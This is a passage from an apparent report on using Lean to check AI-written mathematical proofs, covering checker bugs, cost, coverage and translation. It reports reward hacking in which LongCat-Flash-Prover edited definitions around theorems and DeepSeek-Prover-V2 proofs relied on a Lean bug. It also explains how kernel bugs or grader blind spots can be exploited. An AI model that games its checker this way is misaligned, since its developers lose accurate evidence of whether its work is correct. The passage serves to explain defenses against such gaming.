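A formal checking system also includes the software that prepares the theorem, runs Lean and reports the result. Mistakes in this software can cause false positives even when the kernel works correctly.

The training system for *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) checked that the Lean code was valid and that the theorem's text was unchanged. But the model could edit everything around the theorem, including definitions and commands that could affect it, and this led to severe reward hacking. The developers added a program that inspected the structure of each submission for such changes, then resumed training from step 80. This effectively suppressed the cheating.

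Lean itself also had a fault. In versions before 4.20.0, one command could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had verified in the normal way. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites the case as an example of reward hacking. The benchmarking paper recommends using a corrected version of Lean, listing every assumption behind a proof, and making the check that supplies training rewards as strict as possible. A stricter tool called comparator now rejects proofs that rely on unapproved assumptions.

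Bugs in the kernel are more serious. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, although the recommended check with comparator still worked. The developers fixed it on 22 July. Six days later, they fixed another bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that could defeat comparator too.

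According to a June 2026 presentation from Lean, independent kernels offer some protection because disagreement between them can reveal a bug. One such checker, nanoda, did not share the bug that Kumar found, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and a separate one in nanoda. Both kernel bugs required a deliberately malicious program, so they are less likely to affect ordinary proofs than a language model's grading errors. They matter more in training, which can reward a generator for any submission the checker accepts.

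### Cost, coverage and translation

Formal checking replaces many judgements about prose with the work of writing formal proofs. Early systems needed a great deal of computation for this, and Shao and colleagues give the example of AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal level at the 2024 IMO. A year later, Seed-Prover solved five of the six IMO problems in formal language, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in prose. Small provers now need much less computation to improve. Each GAR training run took about 140 hours of processing on an H100 chip.

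Coverage depends on the subject and the prover. With 32 attempts per problem, GAR raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter prover from 70.5% to 74.2% on miniF2F, which consists largely of competition problems, and from 22.6% to 25.8% on ProofNet's undergraduate theorems. These results come from a small 2025 model and don't represent the limit of what formal provers can do, but a developer who trains such a model on advanced mathematics would often get no positive reward from Lean.

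The lack of a formal proof is also weak evidence that a prose proof is unsound. The prover may have mistranslated a correct step or failed to find the right theorem in Lean's library. A grader that rejected every prose proof a model couldn't formalise could therefore have a high false negative rate. Conversely, a model might write a valid formal proof by a different method from the one in the prose, in which case Lean would confirm the theorem but not the original argument.

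Miranda would have Lean check proofs and use graders only for the statements, reasoning that an AI agent can search for a proof once a faithful formal statement exists. In Miranda's view, writing that statement is the bottleneck, and a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. The argument is strongest for users who want to know whether a theorem is true. It applies less well to teaching or explaining a result, where the prose proof itself matters.

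Judging whether a formal statement is translated correctly is usually easier than judging a long proof, but a language model can still miss some mistranslations. If the generator writes its own formal statements and earns reward when the grader approves them, it can learn which mistranslations the grader misses. A developer can avoid this by having experts approve each statement before optimisation begins and preventing the generator from changing it. The experts need to check each statement only once, however many proofs the generator writes.
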